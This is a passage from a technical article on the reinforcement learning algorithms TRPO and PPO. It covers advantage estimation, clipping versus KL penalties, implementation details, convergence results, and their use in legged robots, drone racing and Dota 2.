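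One update can therefore miss the target by a wide margin before the coefficient adapts. Schulman and colleagues report that this was rare in their experiments, and that the starting value of κ and the factors 1.5 and 2 made little difference.

Unlike clipping, the penalty corrects an overshoot. If a step takes p to 0.99995, the penalty with κ = 1 gives a gradient of about −0.5 with respect to the logit, which points back towards the old policy. Tan and colleagues say more generally that the KL penalty implicitly defines a trust region, whereas the clipped objective only has a region of non-zero gradients, which a step can leave irreversibly.

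### Collecting data and estimating advantages

Each iteration of PPO begins by running several copies of the current policy, called actors, in parallel for a fixed number of steps. In the Atari experiments, eight actors each took 128 steps, for a batch of 1,024 samples. The algorithm stores the states, actions and rewards, and the policy's probability for each action taken, which will be the denominator of the ratio.

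A segment of 128 steps usually stops in the middle of a game, so the full return is unknown. PPO estimates the rest of the return with the critic's prediction for the last state. If the game has ended, the value of what follows is zero. Using zero when only data collection has stopped would teach the critic to undervalue good positions.

PPO then has to turn rewards and predictions into advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a way to mix full returns with one-step estimates, known as GAE. It starts from the one-step error

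δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is how much better one step turned out than the critic expected. Adding the errors of k consecutive steps, discounted by γ, cancels the intermediate predictions. What remains is the k-step estimate, which uses k actual rewards and then the critic:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

GAE averages the estimates for every k, with weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The error δ from l steps ahead appears in every estimate longer than l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λ^l. The average therefore reduces to

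Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

A program can calculate this in one pass from the end of the segment, using Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁ and starting from zero.

For example, suppose an episode has three steps and a single reward of 1 at the end. If γ is 1 and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three states, the one-step errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. With λ = 0, the first action's advantage is 0.1, the rise in the critic's prediction after one step. With λ = 1, it is 0.5, the actual return minus the first prediction. With λ = 0.95, it is about 0.475.

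Setting λ to 1 avoids bias even if the critic is wrong, but includes the noise of every later reward. A smaller λ reduces that noise and introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the values in the 2017 experiments, the estimate depends mostly on errors from about the next 17 steps, compared with about 100 steps for λ = 1.

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE using TRPO to update the policy. Intermediate values of λ did best on pole balancing (0.92 to 0.99, averaged over 21 runs) and on a simulated two-legged robot walking in three dimensions (0.96 to 0.99, over nine runs). After 1,000 updates, equivalent to 5.8 days of walking in real time, the robot had a fast and stable gait. On a task of getting up from the ground, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so the benefit of an intermediate λ depends on the task.

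Near the end of an episode, the usual implementation gives the longest available estimate all the weight meant for estimates that would extend past the end. With ten steps left and λ = 0.95, that estimate gets 63% of the weight, compared with 8% if the weight were spread in the intended proportions. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, corrected the weights and compared the two versions over 20 runs of Lunar Lander, a game in which the last moments before touchdown are critical. The corrected version learned substantially faster. The standard version is still unbiased if the critic is accurate, so the problem is more one of noise than of correctness.

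### Epochs, minibatches and the combined loss

With the advantages fixed, PPO shuffles the batch, divides it into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. A full pass through the batch is an epoch. The robot experiments used batches of 2,048 samples, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs, so PPO took 320 gradient steps before the agent collected new data. Over a million simulation steps, this came to about 156,000 gradient steps. The Atari runs reused data less, with three epochs of four minibatches, or 12 steps per batch.

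Only the first of these steps follows an estimate of the true policy gradient, because after that the data come from an older policy. Döring and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the exact gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance the parameters have moved since the agent collected the batch. Their analysis explains that reusing the batch can help because one step at a safely small learning rate makes little progress, and further steps add to it without new data. They prove convergence for a simplified PPO that ignores every sample outside the clipping range, including those whose gradient the minimum in PPO's objective would keep, and they assume reasonably accurate advantages. They describe the constants in their bounds as huge, so the theorem supports the general design but can't be used to choose the number of epochs.

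The critic learns during the same passes. Its target for each state is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage, and its loss is the squared difference between its current prediction and that target. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) treats the critic's remaining error as a separate source of bias that enters the policy update through GAE and that clipping does not remove.

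PPO computes the advantages before fitting the critic to the new batch, and then keeps them fixed. If it fitted the critic first, the critic could predict that batch perfectly, in which case every δ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

When the policy and critic share a network, PPO trains both on one objective:

L_clip − c₁·(V(s) − target)² + c₂·H

H is the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. In the two-action example, entropy is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and about 0.0005 when p = 0.99995. The entropy bonus helps keep the policy from becoming nearly deterministic too early. The Atari experiments used c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01. The robot comparisons used separate policy and value networks and no entropy bonus.

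PPO's combined objective lets the policy and the critic share layers, which TRPO does not support, but training the critic can still disturb the policy by changing those layers. The clipped objective can counteract this only on a later step, and only for samples where its gradient is not zero.

Implementations often add further safeguards. Lee lists two optional ones: rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size and stopping the epochs early if the KL divergence grows too large. After the last epoch, the agent discards the batch, the updated policy becomes the old policy, and the next iteration begins.

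### The 2017 experiments

Schulman and colleagues first compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robot tasks, including the hopper, swimmer and walker. They ran each setting three times per task, for a million steps each time, and scored each run on its last 100 episodes. The scores below are averages over the 21 runs, again on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result.

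| Limit on the update | Best setting | Score | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target of 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | κ = 3 | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| None | – | −0.39 | – |

All ten settings with a limit scored much better than the setting without one. The ranking of the limits is much less certain. Changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score by 0.12, more than the gap of 0.08 between clipping and the adaptive penalty, and with only three runs per task, chance could explain much of these differences. The adaptive penalty scored barely higher than the best fixed one, but its coefficient doesn't have to be tuned for each new problem.

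"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" then compares PPO (ε = 0.2) with tuned versions of TRPO, a gradient-free search method, a plain policy gradient with an adaptive step size, and A2C with and without a trust region. PPO did better on almost all of the seven tasks. The same tasks had been used to choose ε, which probably favoured PPO a little.

In a further demonstration, PPO trained a three-dimensional humanoid to run, steer towards a moving target, and get up again while cubes hit it. The demonstration did not include a comparison with other methods. The learning rate was also adjusted during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, so clipping was not the only control on update size.

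The largest experiment compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games, with three 10-million-step runs per game. ACER is a more complicated actor-critic method that also learns from stored past experience. The table shows the number of games on which each algorithm had the highest average score.

| Measure | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
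| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

PPO generally learned faster than ACER, but ACER had the higher final score in more games. Counting wins doesn't show how large some of the differences were. On Kangaroo, PPO's final average was 9,929 and ACER's was 50, while on Gopher PPO averaged 2,933 and ACER 37,802. The results favoured ACER for someone who cared only about the final score after 10 million steps, but PPO came close with a much simpler algorithm.

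### What TRPO and PPO compute per update

Both methods start an update with a batch from the old policy and a set of estimated advantages. The differences come afterwards.

| | TRPO | PPO with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Ratio times advantage | The same, made constant for samples that have moved far enough |
| Limit on change | Average KL divergence of at most δ | No incentive to push ratios beyond 1 ± ε |
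| Direction of a step | Gradient adjusted by the Fisher matrix | Ordinary gradient, rescaled by the Adam optimiser |
| Steps per batch | One | 320 in the 2017 robot comparisons, 12 on Atari |
| Check on the result | Line search on the surrogate and the KL divergence | None, unless the implementation stops early on KL |
| Training the critic | A separate step | The same minibatches, and the same loss if the networks share layers |

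In the two-action example, TRPO with δ = 0.01 raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.570, while PPO with ε = 0.2 and steps of size 1 raises it to 0.621. Multiplying the rewards by 100 would leave TRPO's update unchanged, but PPO's first step with the plain gradient would take the logit to 25. Practical versions of PPO avoid this by using Adam, which adjusts for the typical size of the gradient, or by rescaling the advantages.

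A TRPO update can require less computation than ten epochs of PPO, even including the line search and the critic's training. Ten epochs take about as much computation as ten gradients over the full batch. TRPO's gradient and Fisher-matrix products together take about as much as two, if it estimates the matrix from a tenth of the data, as Schulman and colleagues suggested. PPO's practical advantage is that it takes many steps on each batch, and each is an ordinary minibatch gradient step that standard neural-network software already handles.

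## How much of PPO's performance comes from clipping

Most of PPO's lead over TRPO came from features other than clipping in the programs that researchers compared. Later experiments don't support the common explanation that PPO scores higher because clipping limits updates better than TRPO's constraint does. Training does need some limit on the size of updates, but clipping is only one way to provide it, and a lower learning rate can have much of the same effect.

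### Nine details outside the algorithm

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined the standard PPO program in OpenAI's Baselines code library. They found nine features that the PPO paper omits or barely describes, and that the matching TRPO program lacked:

- Value clipping removes the incentive to move the critic's prediction more than ε from its previous value.
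- Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards.
- Orthogonal initialisation changes how the program chooses the networks' starting weights, with a different scale for each layer.
- Learning-rate annealing lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks.
- Reward clipping keeps each reward within a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
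- Observation normalisation rescales the inputs to have mean 0 and variance 1.
- Observation clipping limits the inputs, usually to between −10 and 10.
- Tanh activations replace other functions between the layers of the networks.
- Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5.

Engstrom and colleagues switched the first four on and off in all 16 combinations, using a simulated walker and a humanoid. For each combination, they tried several learning rates with five random seeds and kept the best rate. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each made a large difference, and PPO reached its highest rewards only with all three. They left out the other five because including them would have taken too much computation.

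They then compared PPO and TRPO with and without the extra details, calling PPO without them PPO-M and TRPO with them TRPO+. A fifth version, PPO-NoClip, keeps the details but removes clipping. Each figure is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

| Version | Limit on the update | Extra details | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Standard set | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
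| PPO-M | Clipping | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | KL constraint | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL constraint | Chosen by search | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO-NoClip | None | Chosen by search | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

In the usual comparison, full PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on the walker, 470 on the hopper and 220 on the humanoid. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO trails by 56 points on the walker and leads by 99 on the hopper and 88 on the humanoid. The clipped step therefore explains none of the gap on the walker, about a fifth on the hopper and 40% on the humanoid. Adding the details raised PPO's reward by 17% to 20% across the three tasks, and TRPO's by 9% on the walker, 21% on the hopper and 76% on the humanoid.

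Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between TRPO's step and PPO's has little effect once the details are the same. This seems too strong for the humanoid, where TRPO+ beat PPO by 224 points, more than the 132 that the details added to PPO. Part of TRPO+'s lead may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for its best details and let its KL limit change during training, while PPO kept the standard set.

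### Why ratios leave the clipping range

All ratios start at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, as with the step of size 40 in the two-action example. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the optimiser and its settings therefore strongly affect how far the policy moves.

On the humanoid, they found that PPO's largest ratio regularly exceeded 1 + ε with or without the extra details, yet the average KL divergence stayed under control. Both can happen because a large ratio for a rare action changes the distribution very little. If an action's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04, its ratio is 4, but with only one other action the KL divergence is about 0.017. Without the extra details, the average divergence rose throughout training, whereas with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell, possibly because of learning-rate annealing.

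*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* reports similar violations. With ε = 0.2, more than 30% of ratios ended outside the clipping range on three of its robot tasks, and the largest exceeded 4 on almost all of them. Clipping removes a sample's own gradient, but the other samples still change the shared network, and the optimiser's momentum keeps applying earlier gradients. The paper proves that a small enough step will push a clipped ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole objective points that way. This condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task.

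Keeping a sampled action's ratio within the range would not be enough to limit the KL divergence either. Suppose a policy chooses each of three actions with probability 1/3, and the agent samples the first. If the first action's probability stays the same while the second's falls to 0.0001, the sampled ratio is 1 but the KL divergence is about 2.5. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simple Policy Optimization* that this is an extreme case based on a single sample. Over a large batch, the ratios' average distance from 1 is twice the average total variation, so controlling all the ratios would also control total variation.

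### Training without clipping

In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, PPO-NoClip scored higher than PPO-M on all three tasks. It scored 13% lower than full PPO on the walker, 6% lower on the hopper and about the same on the humanoid.

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* reaches a different conclusion in reply to an earlier paper from the same group. It calls clipping indispensable because removing it or widening ε to 0.6 made training unstable and unsuccessful on every robot task in its experiments.

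Different learning rates probably explain much of the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues used a search to choose rates of 0.00002 to 0.00007 for PPO-NoClip, 5 to 7.5 times lower than their rates for full PPO. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* lists a single rate of 0.0003 for its robot tasks.

The two-action example shows how a lower learning rate can replace clipping. With ε = 0.2 and steps of size 1, clipping stops A's probability at 0.621. Ten unclipped steps of size 0.2 take it to 0.620. The lower rate has to suit the number of steps, though, because without clipping the policy keeps changing if training on the same batch continues.

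### Objectives that pull the policy back

Clipping doesn't bring back a ratio that has passed the limit, so *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* changes the objective to push it back. Its final version, Truly PPO, uses the unclipped term w·A and subtracts 5 times the KL divergence in that state. The penalty applies only when the divergence has reached a threshold, usually 0.03, and the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favours.

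Over ten runs per task, Truly PPO averaged 3,264 on the hopper late in training, compared with 2,849 for PPO, and 4,085 on the walker, compared with 3,276. It was slightly worse on the swimmer, at 94 against 100. Both methods used the same base program, so the extra details can't explain these differences. The paper also proves that a version of the method never makes the policy worse, but the proof requires a penalty as large as the one in TRPO's improvement bound, which is much larger than the 5 used in practice.

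The method of Xie and colleagues, SPO, replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

E[w·A − (|A|/2ε)·(w − 1)²]

For each sample, this objective is highest at a ratio of 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and 1 − ε if it is negative. If the ratio goes past that point, the gradient pushes it back. In the two-action example, the objective peaks at p = 0.6 and would pull p back from 0.621. However, the pull is weak after a huge step. At p = 0.99995, the gradient with respect to the logit is only about −0.0002, while Truly PPO's KL penalty gives about −2.5.

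Xie and colleagues trained PPO and SPO on six robot tasks, changing only the policy objective. With three-layer policy networks, each method scored higher on three tasks. With seven layers, PPO's reward fell on all six, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003, and SPO scored higher on all six. In these deeper networks, the average distance of PPO's ratios from 1 within a batch peaked at between 113 and 4,019, depending on the task, while SPO's stayed below 0.2. The researchers kept the other settings the same for the deeper networks, so the results show that SPO is less sensitive to network depth, but not how well PPO would do with a learning rate chosen for seven layers.

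### Failures that standard tasks don't reveal

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, built three small problems on which standard PPO fails.

One test problem has 100 actions. About half give no reward, about half give 0.5, and a single action gives 1 on average. PPO with clipping settled on a 0.5 action in around half of the runs. If a batch doesn't include the best action, the update makes the 0.5 actions more likely, so the best action is less likely to appear in the next batch. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth of its original value still left 15% of runs stuck. PPO with a KL penalty, with the new policy as the first argument of the KL divergence, found the best action in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, KL-penalised PPO found it in about 30% of runs and clipped PPO in fewer than 10%. Atari games have at most 18 actions,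 so they are unlikely to expose this problem.

The other two problems use continuous actions, which PPO normally draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In one problem, only a narrow range of actions earns a reward. The policy finds this range and its distribution narrows, but samples far from the centre of a narrow Gaussian change it sharply. One such sample can push the policy out of the rewarded range, and clipping does not bring it back. In the other problem, the policy settles on a lower peak in reward because that peak is closer to where the distribution starts.

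Hsu and colleagues found that a KL penalty helped with the first two problems. Replacing the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and can start out almost uniform, fixed both continuous problems and doubled PPO's reward on the standard humanoid task. With Beta policies, the KL penalty did as well as clipping or better on most robot tasks, so clipping's advantage on those tasks seems to depend partly on the Gaussian.

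*KLip-PPO* (2026) suggests why clipping often beats a KL penalty in robot tasks. Clipping has the same gradient as a penalty that applies only to samples outside the clipping range and has a separate weight for each sample. The usual KL penalty has one weight for all samples, so a weight large enough to restrain a few extreme ratios also restrains the rest. In the paper's experiments, the usual penalty matched clipping on easier tasks but did worse on a four-legged ant and the humanoid.

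### A wider search over design choices

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. They randomly varied groups of related choices, always along with the learning rate, and looked mainly at how well the best configurations performed.

PPO's clipped objective scored highest of the six objectives on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When each objective had its best settings, PPO still led on the ant and humanoid tasks. The two objectives that don't keep the new policy near the old one did worst on every task. This is good evidence for limiting how far updates move the policy when the agent reuses data, but the comparison didn't include TRPO.

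Starting with smaller weights in the policy's final layer raised performance on the humanoid by 66%, and observation normalisation was crucial on every task except the hopper. Annealing the learning rate raised performance by 15% on the ant and slightly on the other tasks. Value clipping, which is part of the standard PPO implementation, made results worse at every threshold. Recalculating the advantages before each epoch worked better than keeping them fixed.

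### What convergence theory adds

Recent proofs give conditions under which versions of PPO converge, but they don't show that clipping is better than TRPO's constraint. Döring and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on a small learning rate. Their simplified bound has an error term proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps per batch, divided by the clipping range ε. A wider clipping range therefore improves the guarantee, because it discards less of the gradient.

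*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* studies how PPO with a learned critic and repeated epochs converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may not be the best one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves the stronger result that a simplified PPO converges to the best policy. The proof assumes a finite set of simple policies, a KL penalty and a wide enough clipping range, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

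### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A fair test of two update rules uses the same initialisation, reward scaling, input normalisation, network, action distribution, tasks and amount of experience for both. Comparing full PPO with plain TRPO is not a fair test because they also differ in implementation details such as initialisation and reward scaling.

The two methods should get the same tuning budget rather than the same learning rate, because the best learning rate depends on the update rule. Using one rate for both is still useful for testing how sensitive a method is to the learning rate, but it can make a method look unworkable when it only needs smaller steps.

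Tan and colleagues followed this approach when they tested changes to PPO on 14 tasks. They gave standard PPO 600 tuning trials per task. For the modified versions, they kept the PPO settings found after 500 trials and used at most 100 more trials to tune the new settings. They then trained 64 agents per task with random seeds not used in tuning. One change, multiplying PPO's whole update by a constant, improved results by 5% to 10% on two of the three groups of tasks and not at all on the third. With a weaker baseline or only a few runs, gains of this size would be hard to distinguish from the effect of better tuning.

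## TRPO and PPO in robots and games

The best-known robots and game-playing programs trained with TRPO or PPO learned mostly in simulation, where an agent can fall, crash or lose millions of times without breaking anything. Few of these projects ran a controlled comparison with another algorithm, so they are weak evidence about which update rule is best. They are better evidence of what either method can achieve with a good simulator and suitable observations and rewards.

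### ANYmal: a walking robot trained with TRPO

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, with three motorised joints in each leg. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal's controllers in simulation with TRPO and then copied them to the real robot.

The walking policy observes the direction of gravity, the body's height and velocity, recent joint positions and velocities, the previous action, and a command that sets the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. It outputs 12 target joint positions, which a simple controller converts into motor torques. The reward favours following the command and penalises effort and abrupt movements. The penalties start at 30% of their full weight and grow during training, because the policy tends to learn to stand still if they are large from the start.

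The motors were the hardest part to simulate. Each combines gears, a spring and several layers of control software, all of which add delays. Hwangbo and colleagues recorded less than four minutes of real leg movements and trained a small network on them to predict each motor's torque. The simulator used this network instead of a physical model of the motors. Policies trained with an idealised motor, or with a model the researchers had tuned by hand for more than a week, fell before completing one step on the real robot.

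With the learned motor model, the robot followed random commands with an average speed error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller. It also used 30% less torque. With a second policy, the robot ran at 1.5 m/s, beating ANYmal's previous record of 1.2 m/s, and a third got it back on its feet from all nine fallen positions in the test.

Engineers designed the existing controller, so these results don't compare TRPO with other learning algorithms. Hwangbo and colleagues chose TRPO because it needed almost no tuning, and they used its default settings throughout. The failures with other motor models suggest that an accurate simulator was essential, but another algorithm might have worked just as well.

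### Thousands of simulated robots at once

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a later version of ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. They simulated 4,096 robots and trained the networks on a single graphics processor (GPU), which avoided slow data transfers between processors.

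The policy's observations include 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground, and its actions are again target joint positions. The reward has nine terms. Two encourage the robot to match the commanded speed and turning rate, one favours longer steps, and the rest penalise such things as bouncing, high torques and collisions. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch of terrain moves to a harder one, while a robot that covers less than half the required distance moves to an easier one.

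Between updates, each robot runs for 24 time steps, or about half a second of walking, which gives a batch of 98,304 samples. PPO splits the batch into four minibatches and passes over it five times, for 20 gradient steps, then discards it. Training takes 1,500 updates and finishes in under 20 minutes. Earlier learned controllers for rough terrain took 12 to 120 hours to train.

In simulation, the policy climbed 20 cm steps almost every time. The physical robot also managed stairs and obstacles, but errors in its map of the ground made it less reliable, so the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 m/s.

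Adding more robots eventually stops helping. If the batch size stays the same, each robot contributes fewer consecutive steps, and learning suffered when each contributed fewer than about 25. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to GAE, PPO's method of estimating advantages, which needs rewards from several steps in a row. Using very few robots also lowered performance slightly, probably because successive states of the same robot are similar. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots.

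Besides clipping, the program limited its updates by adjusting the learning rate, as in the humanoid demonstration in the PPO paper. It lowered the rate when the KL divergence rose above twice its target and raised it when the divergence fell below half the target. When an episode ended only because time had run out, the program added the critic's estimate of the reward still to come instead of treating it as zero, which improved total reward by 10% to 20%.

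### Swift: a racing drone

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used PPO to train Swift, a system that flies a small drone through a course of seven gates. A separate vision system works out where the drone is, so the policy never processes camera images. It receives 31 numbers:

- 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation
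- 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone
- 4 for the previous action.

The policy sets the total thrust and three rates of rotation. It earns reward for making progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and controlling the drone smoothly. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the episode. During training, the critic also receives the drone's exact position, orientation and velocity from the simulator. The policy can't have this information on a real drone, but the critic can use it because only the policy runs on the real drone.

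After training the policy for 100 million steps in simulation, the researchers flew the real drone for about 50 seconds in total and measured how its sensors and movements differed from the simulation. They added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the course for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time, 17.47 seconds against 17.96 for the best human. If each race were a coin toss, Swift would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five, so its wins alone are weak evidence that it was the better racer. But its lap times were also lower on average and more consistent over several hundred laps.

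Swift collided with its opponent in four of its ten defeats and with a gate in another four. The policy has no information about the other drone, so it can't slow down when it is safely ahead. Swift could also fail if the lighting changed, because it depends on the course looking much as it did when the researchers trained the vision system.

### OpenAI Five: a team that learned Dota 2

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units.

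The policy has about 159 million parameters, most of them in a layer that carries information from one step to the next. It makes about 20,000 decisions per game. For each decision, it observes roughly 16,000 values, such as the health and position of each visible unit, and chooses from thousands of possible actions.

Winning earns a reward of 5, but only at the end of the game, so the policy also receives smaller rewards for gaining gold and experience and for damaging buildings, and loses 1 point when its hero dies. The program subtracts the opposing team's average reward, so the two teams can't both benefit from the same events. It also mixes each hero's own reward with the team's average. The team's share rose from 30% to 100% during training, so each hero learned basic skills before learning to put the team first. In a smaller experiment with rewards only for winning and losing, the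 policy still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed far more data.

OpenAI Five trained over ten months, using up to about 3 million time steps for each gradient step. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. This figure counts 3,140 games as wins because the human players abandoned them. Without those games, the rate is 99.0%. The games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items, and fixed scripts handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

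At first, the machines playing the games sent data for PPO training only after a game had finished. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old, and the gradients computed from it were often useless or harmful. The final system sent data every 256 time steps and fetched a new copy of the policy about once a minute.

Berner and colleagues measured the effect in smaller runs covering early training. Learning slowed significantly when the data was about 256 gradient steps out of date. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the policy from ever becoming competent. The final system used each sample about once, whereas the robot experiments in the PPO paper used each one ten times. The number of passes that PPO can safely make over a batch therefore varies widely between tasks.

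### When discarding data is affordable

PPO and TRPO need new data for every update, which is practical when a simulator runs much faster than the real world. The table compares simulated experience with computing time. The figures assume 50 steps per simulated second for rough terrain and 100 for Swift.

| Training run | Algorithm | Simulated experience | Computing time | Speed relative to real time |
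|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, walking | TRPO | 9 days | 4 hours | 54 times |
| ANYmal, getting up | TRPO | 79 days | 11 hours | 170 times |
| ANYmal, rough terrain | PPO | 34 days | Under 20 minutes | Over 2,400 times |
| Swift, before fine-tuning | PPO | 12 days | 50 minutes | 330 times |

Running the simulated games and choosing the heroes' actions took about 60% of the money spent on training OpenAI Five, twice as much as computing the gradients. But simulated games and robots can run in parallel with little communication, so adding machines makes it faster to collect a large batch of data.

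A single physical robot would need 34 days of continuous walking to collect as much experience as the rough-terrain policy did. This is where off-policy methods, which can learn from data collected by any earlier policy, have a clear advantage. They store each transition (a state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and train a critic to predict action values. The critic's target for a stored transition is

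r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there. The reward and next state depend on the environment and the stored action, not on the policy that chose it, so old transitions remain useful. The weakness is that the critic may have to evaluate actions that hardly appear in the data. If it overestimates one of them, the policy will learn to prefer it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that on-policy methods such as PPO suit cheap simulation and that off-policy ones are often preferable when robot data are expensive.

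Off-policy learning on real robots can be fast. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot, Minitaur, to walk in a modest number of trials. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) cut the time for learning to walk to 20 minutes. According to *Physical AI*, a system called SERL learned assembly and cable-routing tasks on physical robots in 25 to 50 minutes, with almost perfect success. Besides using data efficiently, SERL needed automatic rewards and a way to reset the task after each attempt.

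*Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on legged robots, describes earlier work that filled a replay buffer in simulation so that learning on the physical robot did not start from scratch.

### Is PPO still the usual choice?

PPO remains the usual choice for training legged and humanoid robots in simulation. *Bridging the Gap* calls it the dominant algorithm in parallel simulation of walking, and *QTOP* (2026) says the same of training humanoids to imitate human movements. Convenience may be part of the reason, since PPO is often the only algorithm that widely used robot-training software supports, as *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) points out.

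Off-policy methods took longer to match PPO in this setting. A 2024 attempt to adapt them to thousands of parallel simulations, described in *Bridging the Gap*, fell short of PPO at walking. Seo and colleagues had more success with FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of the established off-policy algorithms SAC and TD3. On a single consumer GPU, each trained two types of humanoid robot in 15 minutes to walk on rough ground despite random pushes.

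FastSAC and FastTD3 trained walking policies in considerably less elapsed time than PPO, which struggled when pushes came every one to three seconds. On tasks that required copying human movements, both algorithms matched or outperformed PPO. A real robot running a policy trained with FastSAC performed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

One reason for these results is that simulating rough terrain is slow, even on a GPU. While the simulator computes the next step, an off-policy method can take more gradient steps on stored data. The advantage also depended on careful tuning, because a straightforward version of FastSAC had been unstable. Seo and colleagues had to change its exploration settings, network normalisation and critic, among other things. Tuning PPO as thoroughly might narrow the gap, but PPO is no longer clearly the fastest option, even when simulated data are plentiful.

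### Several agents learning at once

TRPO's improvement bound assumes the environment stays the same while the policy changes. An agent's teammates are part of its environment, so if they are also learning, the environment changes at every update. Two agents' updates can then reduce performance when combined, even if each would have improved it alone.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a game in which two agents each choose a number and both receive the product as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The averages start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. A KL limit of 0.5 allows each agent to move its average by up to 1.

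The first agent's partner tends to choose positive numbers, so the first agent raises its average to 0.75. If the second agent didn't change its average, the expected reward would rise to 0.1875. But the second agent's partner tends to choose negative numbers, so the second agent lowers its average to −0.75 at the same time. Together, the two updates reduce the expected reward to −0.5625.

A tighter KL limit does not fully solve the problem. With δ = 0.01, the first pair of updates would raise the expected reward to about −0.012, but the two averages would stay equal in size and opposite in sign, so the expected reward could never rise above zero.

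Kuba and colleagues solve this problem by updating the agents one after another. In the example with the larger limit, the first agent moves to 0.75 as before. The second agent takes this change into account and raises its average to 1.25, which gives an expected reward of 0.94.

The method works because the advantage of a joint action splits into one part for each agent. With two agents,

A(s, a¹, a²) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²)

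where A¹ is the advantage of the first agent's action when the second follows its old policy, and A² is the further gain from the second agent's action, given what the first one did. Each agent maximises its own part minus a KL penalty like the one in TRPO's bound. It can always score zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so the sum is never negative and the team's performance cannot fall.

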